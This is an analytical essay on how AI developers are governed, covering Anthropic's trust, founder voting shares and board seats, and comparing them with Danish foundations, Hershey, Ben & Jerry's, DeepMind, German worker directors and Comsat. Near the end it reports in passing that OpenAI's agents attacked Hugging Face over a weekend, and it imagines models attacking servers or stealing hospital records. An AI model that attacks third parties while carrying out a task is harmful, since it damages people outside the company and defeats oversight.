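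The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' Class F share alone carries 50.1% of this vote, so they can outvote all other shareholders combined. Selling more Class A stock to the public doesn't reduce that percentage.

The seven founders hold the share through a company called Founder LLC, and a majority of the continuing founders decides how to vote it. While all seven remain, four of them can settle the general vote. If the founders can't reach a majority, their votes generally follow the same proportions as the Class A vote, so public investors would then decide.

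Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic's stock, but their shares are nonvoting Class N stock. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and three other companies also bought new Class N shares alongside the public offering. These shares generally convert to voting Class A stock if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, but the buyer gets only a portion of the 49.9%. Suppliers therefore have very little influence over who sits on the board.

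Before the listing, common shareholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei. Investors with preferred shares elected one, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Anthropic created the investors' seat in 2023 to give investors a direct voice on the board "into the future", but the seat lasted only about three years. The general vote now fills all three seats, so the founders have gained control of the one that belonged to investors. The trust has four seats under both arrangements.

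### The seat the trust does not fully control

A different rule applies to one of the trust's four directors, the "designated" director. If the trust elects this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of Anthropic's employees, 凤凰网 reports. loops's account of the earlier charter mentions no such check, so Anthropic probably added it for the listing.

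The trust freely controls three of the seven directors, and the founders control three. When the two groups disagree, the seventh, designated director has the deciding vote.

The nominating committee includes Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, board chair and one of its seven founders. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do this job, but it exempts a "controlled company", meaning one where a single holder can elect most of the board. According to the Reuters report, Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. It has used the exemption to put Amodei on the committee. The trust's control of the board therefore legally allows an executive to help review the trust's own choice of director.

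Suppose Anthropic's executives want to release a model that the trustees consider too dangerous. The trustees cannot forbid the release, but they can explain their worries to the directors. If four directors agree, the board can tell the executives to wait. The three directors elected by the founders would probably support the executives, especially if Dario and Daniela Amodei were still among them. The trustees would then need the agreement of all four directors they had elected themselves.

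If one of the three ordinary trust directors sides with the executives, the trustees can replace that director and the board can vote again. If the designated director sides with them, the nominating committee can refuse the removal. The employees then decide by a vote, and the model might have been on sale for weeks by the time they finish voting.

A power to replace directors is therefore a poor way to stop a particular release. It works better in advance, because a director who knows the trustees will judge her may ask harder questions from the start. This effect is weaker on the designated director, who knows that a refusal by the committee and a vote of the staff could let her keep her job.

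Employees could still be good judges. They know far more about what happens inside Anthropic than the trustees do, and many joined because they worry about AI. Class E also excludes the co-founders, so the people whose plans are in dispute don't vote. But the voters work for those people, and staff who own Anthropic stock gain when its price rises. OpenAI's staff had similar interests in 2023, when they took their chief executive's side against the board. If Anthropic's trustees try to remove a director who is popular with the founders, they should probably expect the staff to side against them too.

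### Who can change or end the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and did not intend every detail to be permanent. In 2023 it expected most changes to be made by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. But "failsafe" provisions let a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to increase as the trust gained power.

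The exact thresholds for changing or ending the trust have been hard to establish. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* reports that, until November 2025, an earlier charter let holders of 75% of the voting power change the provisions on the trust, not counting the trust's own stock and non-voting preferred shares. A second route required majorities of both the founders' stock and the preferred stock. Fortune (2026) was still reporting in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

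By October the charter itself no longer contained a way for shareholders to override the trust. loops found only a procedure for turning the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares, which needed the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. He concluded that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The trust also appears to have signed a separate "Voting Agreement", which was not public either and could conceivably oblige the trustees to choose directors in a particular way.

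The trust agreement was still undisclosed on 22 October, four days before Anthropic filed for its listing. The filing describes the trust in much more detail than Anthropic had before, and Zinner, Popular AI and Reuters all base their accounts on that description. But the description is the company's own summary, and anyone who wants to know what happens in an unusual case, such as trustees disagreeing about whether to accept their own abolition, needs the full text of the agreement.

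Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. The rule on the designated director supports a narrower claim. A committee that includes a founder can refuse the trust's choice, and employees can then reject it. Since that seat decides the majority, the committee and employees together can prevent the trust from controlling the board. They could not use this rule to remove the trust's other three directors or abolish the trust.

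It is less certain whether the founders and employees also have broader power over the trust. Stokel-Walker writes that changing the structure would be very difficult and would require substantial agreement among several parties, which suggests that two groups couldn't do it alone. The Class E shares also carry votes only on limited matters. On this evidence, Mowshowitz is right about control of the board, but his claim is unproven for the survival of the trust.

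The details affect how many Class A votes the founders would need. If the old 75% threshold still applied and the founders' Class F votes counted towards it, the founders would start with 50.1% and need another 24.9 percentage points from the 49.9 that belong to Class A. That is almost exactly half of the Class A votes, and employees and the founders themselves hold some of those. If the threshold were 85%, the founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes, which would be much harder to get.

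The same calculation is more reassuring about a revolt by investors. Without the founders, all the Class A holders together have only 49.9% of the general vote, so they could never reach a supermajority. Unless the failsafe uses a different count, the listing means that investors can no longer end the trust without the founders' support.

Anthropic has also planned for the special shares to disappear. Once most of the founders have gone and the Class F share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms. Shareholders could then replace only some of their directors each year, which would slow a hostile takeover. If the Class T share passed to someone not committed to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit. Under PBC law, though, that duty leaves directors a great deal of freedom.

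### A shield for the mission, or more power for insiders?

Anthropic justifies the Class F share by saying that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the plan was meant to help insulate the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. The company had good reason to worry about such pressure. If it had listed with ordinary shares alone, a few large funds might have won the three seats that the trust doesn't fill and used them to argue for faster releases at every board meeting.

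The founders' votes also make it harder for investors to remove Anthropic's legal duty to the public. The trust elects most of the directors, and the founders have most of the votes. If Anthropic's charter keeps Delaware's default rule for giving up PBC status, the company would normally need both groups to agree before dropping that duty, and no outside investor could force them to.

The less flattering reading is that Anthropic created the trust to supervise its leaders and has now given those leaders more power. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked shareholders to approve the new class of stock, and its leaders had never had extra votes before. The founders now control three seats, and one founder sits on the committee that can challenge the trust's choice for a fourth. The founders also own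 a great deal of Anthropic stock, while the trust was supposed to give power to trustees who own none.

Both readings are correct, but they are about different dangers. The new structure protects the mission well against a shareholder who wants higher profits and doesn't care about safety, but less well against founders who care about safety and persuade themselves that Anthropic has to move faster than it should. The second danger seems more serious, because Anthropic's leaders had their own reasons to move fast well before the company went public.

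Anthropic could also have protected itself from investors without giving the founders this power, by issuing the 50.1% share to the trust. A fair objection is that four or five people who choose their own successors would then control the whole board, and nobody could correct them if they were wrong. The trustees also know much less about AI than the founders do. But Anthropic could have avoided this problem too, for example by requiring the trust and the founders to agree on how to use the share.

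The trust may regain power over time. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. That would help future generations more than present ones, because the trust is weakest in the years when Anthropic expects to build its most consequential models.

### The trustees' record

Decisions that Anthropic made differently because of the trust are hard to find. In 2026, the company limited the release of Mythos, a powerful model that it could have sold widely. This was the sort of case Anthropic had in mind when it created the trust. The trustees may have encouraged the decision or only heard about it, but outsiders can't tell which, because the trust doesn't have to make public filings.

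No trustee is publicly known to have opposed a decision by Anthropic's management. Trustees may have done so privately, since they have good reason to keep disagreements private if they want executives to keep confiding in them. OpenAI's safety committee doesn't publish its objections either, but its chair has testified that the committee delayed models. Nobody connected with Anthropic's trust has given comparable evidence. The 2026 Public Benefit Report by Anthropic (2026) ends with a commentary from the trustees, which gives them a regular opportunity to speak, but criticising the company there would be awkward because Anthropic publishes the report.

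The trust's record on appointments is easier to judge. It has recruited well-known people with careers outside Anthropic, including Narasimhan and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who is the board's lead independent director. They don't depend on Anthropic for their reputations, and they could afford to resign. But like the trustees, they are mostly experienced leaders of large organisations, with no background in AI safety research.

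The trust has also been slow to use its power. It appointed Narasimhan on 14 April 2026, which brought the number of directors it had chosen to four. In May one of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest. The trust had not replaced him by late October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. The charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie.

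For at least five months, then, the trust was entitled to a board majority but did not have one. During those months Anthropic prepared for its listing and asked shareholders to approve the founders' special share. The trustees may have supported both plans, in which case a fourth director would have changed nothing. Finding a qualified person without conflicts can also take a long time. But if the trustees had wanted to oppose the founders' share, one of the people who would receive it could have broken a tie against their three directors, unless his conflict of interest had kept him from voting.

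## What earlier mission-controlled companies show

Anthropic's trust dates from 2023 and the OpenAI Foundation took its present form in October 2025, so neither has had to resist commercial pressure for long. Some older companies have been under similar control for generations. The Carlsberg Foundation, a Danish charity, has controlled the brewer Carlsberg for more than 140 years.

### Foundation-owned companies in Denmark

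An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that holds a controlling stake in a business, usually because the founder gave it the shares. Denmark has enough of them for researchers to compare foundation-controlled companies statistically with other companies. The best known is the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk.

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 other Danish companies from 2003 to 2012. The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees and the others 38, so the paper also compared the foundation-owned companies separately with large companies and with family companies.

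Foundation-owned companies had a 30% chance of surviving beyond 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies. Part of this gap arises because founders often hand over a company some 30 years after starting it, so companies that failed early never had the chance to become foundation-owned. But the gap persists among companies that reached age 30. By age 60, 30% of the foundation-owned ones no longer existed, compared with 80% of the others.

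Foundation-owned companies also borrowed less. Equity, the owners' own money, financed 52% of their assets, compared with 42% at other companies. Adjusting for size and profitability still left a gap of about six percentage points between foundation-owned and family companies.

The evidence that foundation-owned companies plan for the longer term is weaker. On an index of long-term behaviour that runs from 0 to 1, they scored 0.48 and other companies scored 0.46. Most of the difference came from how they financed themselves. Foundation ownership made no significant difference, after adjustments, to the employee part of the index, which covers pay and job cuts. On investment, foundation-owned companies scored slightly below other large companies.

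In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Schröder and Thomsen (2025) matched foundation-owned listed companies around the world with others of similar size in the same industry. The foundation-owned companies earned a return on assets 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher. Many economists would expect the opposite, because foundation directors gain nothing personally from profits. The foundation-owned companies did especially well in the life sciences, where customers can hardly judge quality for themselves, as Hansmann's theory of contract failure would predict.

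The Danish study's funding is a reason for some caution. In a *Corrigendum* (2019), Thomsen and colleagues disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped to fund it. Foundation-owned companies are also very rare. In an article for the Carlsberg Foundation, Thomsen roughly estimates that there are 4,300 independent ones in the world, or 0.002% of all companies.

### Survival is a poor measure of protection

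We can't tell from Carlsberg's longevity whether its foundation has reduced the harm that alcohol does, because a company can last for a century without protecting anyone outside it.

*Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), also by Schröder and Thomsen, comes closer to measuring effects on outsiders. It found that listed foundation-owned companies had better environmental and social ratings than matched companies, and that they kept up this work during the financial crisis. However, an earlier draft had found them ahead of family companies but only "no worse" than investor-owned ones, so the result may depend on the sample or the method. Such ratings also rely heavily on companies' own reports, and a good score might have been little help in judging the chance that a company's product would attack a stranger's servers.

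Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Thomsen and colleagues think it very likely that some founders choose a foundation because their company already takes a long view. Danish foundations also answer to a public supervisor, the Danish Business Authority. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of the international evidence, warns that the model needs "a climate of good governance that cannot be taken for granted".

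A deeper problem is that most of these foundations aren't trying to steer what their companies do. Eldar and Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* distinguishes two reasons for a nonprofit to control a business. It may want income for its charitable work, in which case the business can pursue profit much as its competitors do, or it may want the business itself to behave differently. The paper puts Novo Nordisk, Ikea and Rolex in the income group, and OpenAI before its restructuring in the other. According to the paper, the restructuring appears to have moved OpenAI towards the income model.

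But a foundation interested only in income would not need a committee that can halt a release. The OpenAI Foundation is trying both to raise money and to oversee what the company releases, and the good Danish results are mostly about raising money.

In 2021 work cited by Schroeder and Thomsen, Hansmann and Thomsen found higher profits where the foundation's board was more independent of the company's board. OpenAI's two boards have mostly the same members. The finding is about profit rather than safety, but it weakens the argument that separate boards would be bad for business.

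Hershey, Ben & Jerry's and DeepMind each faced a conflict between a guardian and the company's commercial interests. Their cases can show what happens in such a conflict, which averages can't.

### Hershey: the guardian wanted to sell

Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, left control of his company to a trust that supports a school for needy children. In 2002 the trust owned nearly a third of the company's stock and held most of the votes. The stock also made up more than half of the trust's wealth, so a long slump in the chocolate business could have reduced the money available to the school.

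In July 2002 the trustees announced plans to sell Hershey and spread the money across other investments. Hershey's share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. The chewing-gum company Wrigley offered $12.5 billion, Lincoln Daily News later reported. Local people feared for the jobs and the town that depended on the company.

Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, sued to stop the sale because of the harm it would do to central Pennsylvania. In September he won a preliminary injunction, which blocked the sale until the case was decided. The trustees gave up on the sale, and the share price fell to $65.

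The pressure to sell came from the trustees' respectable wish to protect the children's money, not from greedy investors. Nothing in the trust deed required the trustees to keep the company, and Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* points out that Hershey himself had considered selling more than once. The outcome depended on that gap in the deed and on the state's power to supervise charities, which allowed the attorney general to go to court. He argued that "the public is the ultimate beneficiary of all charitable trusts". Philanthropy Roundtable regards this as a novel argument that got trust law backwards, since the trust existed for the school.

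In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, Klick and Sitkoff (2008) used movements in Hershey's share price to estimate that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth. The trust owned nearly a third of the stock, so protecting the town would have cost the trust, and therefore the school's children, more than $800 million.

Klick and Sitkoff also conclude that society as a whole was worse off. A share price can't establish that, because it leaves out what the town's workers, shops and schools would have lost if a buyer had closed factories. Those losses might well have been smaller than the $2.7 billion, but nobody measured them.

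Hershey is an encouraging case for people outside a company, because a state official protected the townspeople even though they had no rights under the trust. But the townspeople were also voters in an election he was trying to win, and the children the trust supports had much less political influence.

### Ben & Jerry's: a guardian without the controls

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the sale agreement set up an independent board to protect the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. The independent directors could choose their own successors, much as Anthropic's trustees do. Unilever kept responsibility for finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

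This division worked fairly well until pursuing the mission became expensive. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Several American states responded by pulling pension money out of Unilever. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, who kept selling ice cream there. The independent board sued, failed to get an injunction and settled.

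The board sued again in 2024. It accused Unilever of silencing the company's political statements, and later of trying to dismantle the board. In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became the company's new owner. Magnum introduced rules for the independent board, including a nine-year limit on service, and these forced out the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and other long-serving directors.

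The dispute got worse in 2026. In June co-founder Ben Cohen accused Magnum of destroying the Ben & Jerry's brand by stopping it from criticising President Trump. Magnum called Ben & Jerry's a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum*, 2026). In July the Ben & Jerry's charitable foundation said its funding had been cut and its operations were at risk. Magnum replied that it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, 2026).

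On 21 August a federal judge dismissed most of the lawsuit. *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026) reported that claims about payments and governance survived, with Magnum replacing Unilever in the case. Ten days later Ben & Jerry's had three new independent directors, with experience in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice, according to *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026). In September Magnum accused Mittal of having been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (Claims Journal, 2026). This is one side's allegation in a bitter dispute, and it doesn't settle who was right about the mission.

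The most important clause divided responsibility for the mission from responsibility for operations. Almost any serious decision about a product or a public statement involves both, and the owner employed the people who carried it out. The independent directors could object and go to court, but they couldn't instruct the chief executive. Magnum was also able to change who was eligible to sit on the board. The surviving governance claims may still lead a court to decide whether it was entitled to do so.

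The new directors may be excellent guardians, but any guardian is in a weak position if management can change the terms of membership. A developer's charter should prevent management from changing those terms. Anthropic's trust is safer in this respect because the company's executives don't decide who stays on it.

Ben & Jerry's had a board willing to sue, which OpenAI may lack. If OpenAI broke the contract behind its safety committee's powers, the Foundation's directors would have to sue a company whose board is mostly the same people.

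### DeepMind: independence after the sale

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on the laboratory's co-founder, argues that Hassabis sold it on the condition that its technology would not be used for purposes such as autonomous weapons. But Google owned the laboratory after the sale, and no outside body held shares or votes that could enforce such a condition.

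DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) reported that they wanted an independent legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, because they feared a single company controlling powerful AI. Google ended the talks without agreeing to one. By then its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had described AI as the key to Google's future, and its parent Alphabet had invested billions in it.

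Timing probably decided this outcome. Before the sale, DeepMind's founders could have refused to sell without a separate board or a special share. Afterwards, they depended on their owner for money and were asking it to give up control of an asset that was becoming more valuable every year. Their staff could still have threatened to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but such a threat is hard to sustain through years of negotiation.

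In return, the founders got a parent company that could fund their work. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes Google as a parent that "prints cash", which OpenAI and Anthropic still lack. DeepMind has never had to impress new investors every few months. Google's ownership replaced commercial pressure from many sources with pressure from Google alone, which can overrule the laboratory.

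In August 2026 Hassabis stepped aside as DeepMind's chief executive. Several engineers told Fortune they feared that the longstanding firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind will keep its research autonomy. It may, but only for as long as Google allows.

The condition about military use seems not to have lasted. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* recounts how a researcher, Alex Turner, resigned after failing to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for nearly any purpose, including autonomous weapons. Anthropic, which has its own board, went to court over limits on military use. This is some evidence that independence matters, though Anthropic's leaders might simply have cared more about the issue.

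### Money, speed and scale

Thomsen and colleagues think foundation ownership suits companies that can finance much of their growth from their own cash flow. Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk had decades to do that. OpenAI and Anthropic need far more money, much sooner, so they have to keep outside investors willing to fund them, even if those investors can't elect the board.

A stock market listing may also weaken a foundation's influence. Schröder and Thomsen found that listed foundation-owned companies earned a return on assets 3.4 percentage points lower than similar private ones, and invested less. They suggest that outside shareholders' demand for short-term earnings may explain this. Anthropic is already listed, and OpenAI plans to be.

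A guardian of an AI developer also has much less time to act. Pennsylvania had about two months to stop the sale of Hershey, and the company was still intact when the court ruled. The second Ben & Jerry's lawsuit has lasted about two years. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over a single weekend, so a right to sue could not have prevented the damage. The guardian needs powers it can use before harm occurs, such as approving how the company monitors its tests.

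The possible harm is larger, too. A bad sale of Hershey could have devastated one town, and a timid Ben & Jerry's would have deprived the public of some political statements. Neither case shows whether a guardian would hold firm when a decision involved both enormous profits and a risk of irreversible harm to millions of people. Larger stakes might make officials more willing to intervene than they were in Hershey's case. But Pennsylvania's attorney general was protecting residents of the state, whereas many of the people an AI model could harm live in other countries, and candidates for office in California or Delaware don't need their votes.

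## Board seats and spokespersons for users, non-users and future generations

Pennsylvania's attorney general had a reason to protect the people of Hershey, because they could vote for him. People outside an AI developer would have similar leverage if they chose one of its directors, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a director chosen this way. The OpenAI Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees are supposed to serve humanity, but the public did not elect them.

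### What a seat involves

A stakeholder seat is a place on a company's board for someone who represents a group other than the shareholders. Whoever designs one has to decide who nominates and elects the director, whom she must serve, what she may tell the people she represents, and what powers she has on the board.

If executives draw up the list of candidates, voters can only choose among people the executives already like. Consumer groups or a randomly chosen panel of citizens could draw up the list instead.

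Who votes matters just as much, because the same person may want different things as a customer and as a citizen. Some of OpenAI's users threatened to leave when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. But *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". A director elected by subscribers might therefore press for faster releases, while one chosen by citizens might press for slower ones.

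A director elected by outsiders could not serve only her voters, because she would owe her duties to the corporation and its stockholders, like any other director of a public benefit corporation. She could lawfully give outsiders' interests a lot of weight, but the existing directors can already do that, so the seat would change only who does the weighing.

An elected director also couldn't tell her voters very much, because directors normally have to keep what they learn in the boardroom confidential. When GPT-6 Astra found two unreported flaws in popular browsers, a director who warned the browsers' users would also have alerted attackers. But voters can't judge a representative who never reports back. One compromise would be to let her publish her votes and a short explanation a few months later, with the security details removed.

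A public director's powers could range from a voice to a veto. Paul Christiano has a voice as a non-voting observer on the OpenAI company's board. A vote would give the public director more power, but only when the other directors disagree. At Anthropic, the trust freely controls three of the seven seats and the founders control three, so a public director in the seventh could settle any dispute between them. A veto would work even when the other directors all agree, but it would have to be narrow. If it covered every decision, she could also block a safety measure that her voters found annoying.

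### Worker directors in Germany

The best evidence on stakeholder seats comes from German companies, many of which must let workers elect part of the supervisory board. This board appoints, monitors and can dismiss the company's executives. Workers elect a third of it at companies with 501 to 2,000 employees and half at larger ones, where the chair, usually a shareholder representative, can break a tie.

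Companies with worker directors are usually larger than those without, so simply comparing the two groups wouldn't tell us much about the directors' effect. A 1994 change in German law created something closer to an experiment. Until then, almost every German stock corporation, however small, had to give workers a third of its board seats. Parliament kept this rule for existing corporations but abolished it for those registered on or after 10 August 1994, unless they had more than 500 employees. The politicians reached this compromise only in late May, so founders had little time to choose which rule their company would fall under. Older companies could not avoid the rule by registering again.

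*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compared corporations registered in the two years before the cutoff with those registered in the two years after. It also checked the results against limited liability companies, whose rules did not change, in case companies of different ages behave differently anyway.

Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages. The estimates ranged from 0.4% to 2.3% higher pay, too small to distinguish from zero, and the researchers could rule out an increase above 4%. Workers' share of the companies' income didn't rise either.

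The companies with worker directors had, if anything, more capital per worker than those without, and they produced 2% to 8% more value per worker. The finding on capital contradicts a famous 1979 prediction by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling that workers with power over a company would start "eating it up", and that investors would then stop funding it.

Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, report similar findings from Finland, which gave workers at companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation in 1991. Wages rose slightly, and productivity rose more. Companies and workers negotiate the form of representation, and they often choose one that shares information but gives workers little formal power. Recent research on large French companies has produced similar results.

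This evidence should reassure investors more than outsiders. Jäger and Schoefer's first explanation for the small effects is that shareholders can nearly always outvote the workers. If worker-elected directors with a third of the board seats can't noticeably raise workers' pay, one director for the public probably can't stop a release that the other directors want.

The study may have missed some of the worker directors' influence. Germany's unions and employers negotiate much of the country's pay outside the boardroom, so wages may not reflect that influence well. Most supervisory boards also decide unanimously, and the worker directors may have changed some proposals before the vote. Wage data would not show whether they had prevented a dangerous product. The study's companies were also mostly small, and none was deciding whether to release a product that could attack other people's servers.

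### Why workers are easier to represent

A company knows who its workers are. The workers can elect a director by secret ballot, they know some of the candidates, and they can tell whether their director has been useful. Most German worker directors also sit on their company's works council, an elected body that deals with management about hours and working conditions, and unions train them. As a last resort, workers can strike.

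ChatGPT's users have almost none of these advantages. They are scattered across the world, one person can open several accounts, and most of them would have little reason to study the candidates. Low turnout would make the seat easy to win. If 500 million people could vote and one in 500 did, 500,001 votes would guarantee victory. A rival developer, a political movement or OpenAI itself could mobilize that many voters.

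Non-users are even harder to represent, because all they have in common is that they don't use the product. A hospital patient whose records an AI agent might steal, a translator who has lost her job and a villager living near a data centre could not easily agree on a candidate. People who are not yet born cannot take part in choosing one.

A director elected by the developer's staff could keep a guardian well informed, but would be less reliable as the guardian of people outside the company. The staff know more about the models than any outsider does, and their director could hear about a worrying test from the engineers who ran it. That would be particularly useful at OpenAI, where the dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may have made others afraid to speak up. But staff often own shares in the company, and in 2023 most of OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman against the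 board.

### Comsat's presidential directors

If the public can't easily elect a director, a government can appoint one. The United States tried this in 1962 with the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat. U.S. Congress' *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, the part of the law that set up Comsat, describes it as a for-profit corporation that would not be a government agency. Congress kept the right to change or repeal the law at any time.

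U.S. Congress' *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* (1962), as amended in 1969, let the President fill three of the fifteen seats on Comsat's board with the Senate's consent. In 1975 the telephone and telegraph companies that owned Comsat stock elected six directors, and the other shareholders elected six. The telephone companies were among Comsat's main customers, so some users had seats, but they were large corporations that had bought shares. Telephone callers who owned no shares had to rely on the President's appointees to represent them.

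In April 1975 the White House (1975) announced that President Ford was reappointing Frederic Donner, a former chairman and chief executive of General Motors, to one of the three public seats. Donner surely understood company finances, but he came from the same business circles as the directors the shareholders had elected. A President looking for a respectable candidate will often choose someone from those circles.

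Little is known about how the three directors behaved. The Act gave them no separate duty to the public, and the other twelve directors could always outvote them, so even a determined public director would have had to rely on persuasion. Comsat therefore shows that a profit-making company can have public directors on its board, but it offers very little evidence about whether they protect anyone.

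A presidential appointee might also be a poor choice for an AI developer's board. Austin describes how President Trump threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory powers against AI companies that tried to slow development. A director chosen by his administration would presumably have wanted GPT-6 Astra released sooner. The seat would represent only Americans, though many of the people a model can harm live elsewhere.

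### Whose interests should count?

Political philosophers have a principle that also covers people in other countries. Fung and Gray (2024) write in *The All-Affected Principle* that if a collective decision affects you, you should be able to influence it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, says the principle is appealing because people with no say in such decisions are likely to be subject to forces they can hardly control. This fairly describes Hugging Face's position in July 2026.

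The political philosopher Robert Goodin concluded that the principle has to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which in practice means nearly everyone, on nearly every question. Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who takes part and what options they consider. It would therefore be circular to use the result of a vote to work out who should have voted. If OpenAI's board discusses only whether to release a model on Tuesday or Thursday, hardly anyone outside the company seems affected, but if it also discusses scrapping the model, the number of people affected becomes enormous.

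A narrower principle would give a say only to people subject to a decision, as citizens are subject to a law. For an AI developer, this might cover users, who have to accept the company's terms, but not the patients of a hospital that a model attacks. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) find serious difficulties with even the best version of this idea and suggest treating it as one part of the broader principle.

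The broader principle leaves open how much say each person should have. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss whether people with more at stake should get more votes. Suppose that delaying a model would cost 500 million users a dollar each and spare a million hospital patients an expected loss of $1,000 each. If everyone votes in their own interest, the users win by 500 to one when each person has one vote, but the patients win by two to one when votes are proportional to stakes, because they stand to lose $1 billion and the users $500 million.

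Goodin and Ana Tanasoca suggest instead giving everyone the same total voting power and letting them divide it across decisions as they like. The patients could then use most of theirs on this one release. But they would have to know that the release concerned them, and most patients don't know what software their hospital runs.

Under the first kind of weighting, somebody has to estimate everyone's stakes before the vote, and once they have done so, the vote adds nothing. A conscientious director would compare $1 billion with $500 million anyway. For people who can't realistically take part, then, the principle mainly requires a decision-maker who counts their losses in full, and it doesn't require a ballot.

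### A spokesperson nobody can dismiss

It is difficult to make sure that someone who speaks for future generations represents their interests. Voters can throw out a politician who neglects them, but people living in 2126 can't throw out someone who claims to speak for them now, or correct her if she has misunderstood what they want. One spokesperson might sincerely say that future people would want AI developed slowly, because a catastrophe could prevent them from ever existing. Another might say, just as sincerely, that they would want it developed quickly, for the medicines it could help create.

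Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, makes a related objection to the directors OpenAI and Anthropic already have. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits* (2026), he calls them unaccountable "mission" directors and doubts that they will help humanity. A spokesperson for future generations would be even less accountable. Making directors answer to investors would protect investors, but would give future people no more protection than they have in an ordinary company. It seems better to find a living person other than an investor who can judge the spokesperson's work.

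John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, look for ways of doing this in government. The two philosophers argue that because far more people may live in the future than are alive today, steering it well matters enormously. They think governments neglect the future partly because politicians lack information about it, partly because they don't care enough, and partly because elections punish those who do. They propose four reforms:

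- Independent research bodies inside government would report on long-term trends and the likely effects of policy.
- Futures assemblies, each with 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens, would advise on behalf of future generations. Members would serve for about two years on something like a legislator's salary.
- Posterity impact statements would set out a proposed law's long-term effects and how its sponsors plan to reduce any harm.
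- A second house of parliament, also chosen largely at random, would represent future people and have to approve every law.

John and MacAskill think governments could introduce the first three soon, but describe the fourth as speculative. Several features of the assembly are meant to prevent capture. Randomly chosen members need no campaign donors, good pay makes them harder to bribe, and short terms give lobbyists less time to befriend them. The assembly would also set its own agenda, so the government couldn't stop it from discussing awkward subjects.

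An AI developer could copy the posterity impact statement without changing its board. Before a release, someone would have to write down the slow damage that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves out. But the company would be judging its own product, so it would be tempted to write something bland.

The most original idea is to give members of the second house pensions that depend on how their decisions turn out several decades later, perhaps as judged by the members serving at that time. Those members would in turn be judged by their own successors. A developer could pay one or two directors this way, which would at least give them different incentives from colleagues whose shares gain value as soon as a model sells well. It would work best for moderate harms, because the prospect of a smaller pension would add little to anyone's reasons for avoiding irreversible damage to civilisation.

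### Israel, Hungary and Wales

A few governments have already appointed spokespersons for future people. Their experience gives some idea of how much power a spokesperson can have before somebody takes it away.

| Office | Who chose its head | Main power | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 2001 | The Speaker of parliament, from a shortlist by politicians and academics | Time to prepare an opinion, which could delay a bill | Abolished after one term |
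| Hungary, 2008 | Parliament | Investigating complaints and challenging environmental decisions | Merged into a general ombudsman's office in 2012 |
| Wales, 2016 | Welsh ministers, after consulting a parliamentary committee | Reviewing public bodies, which must reply | Still operating |

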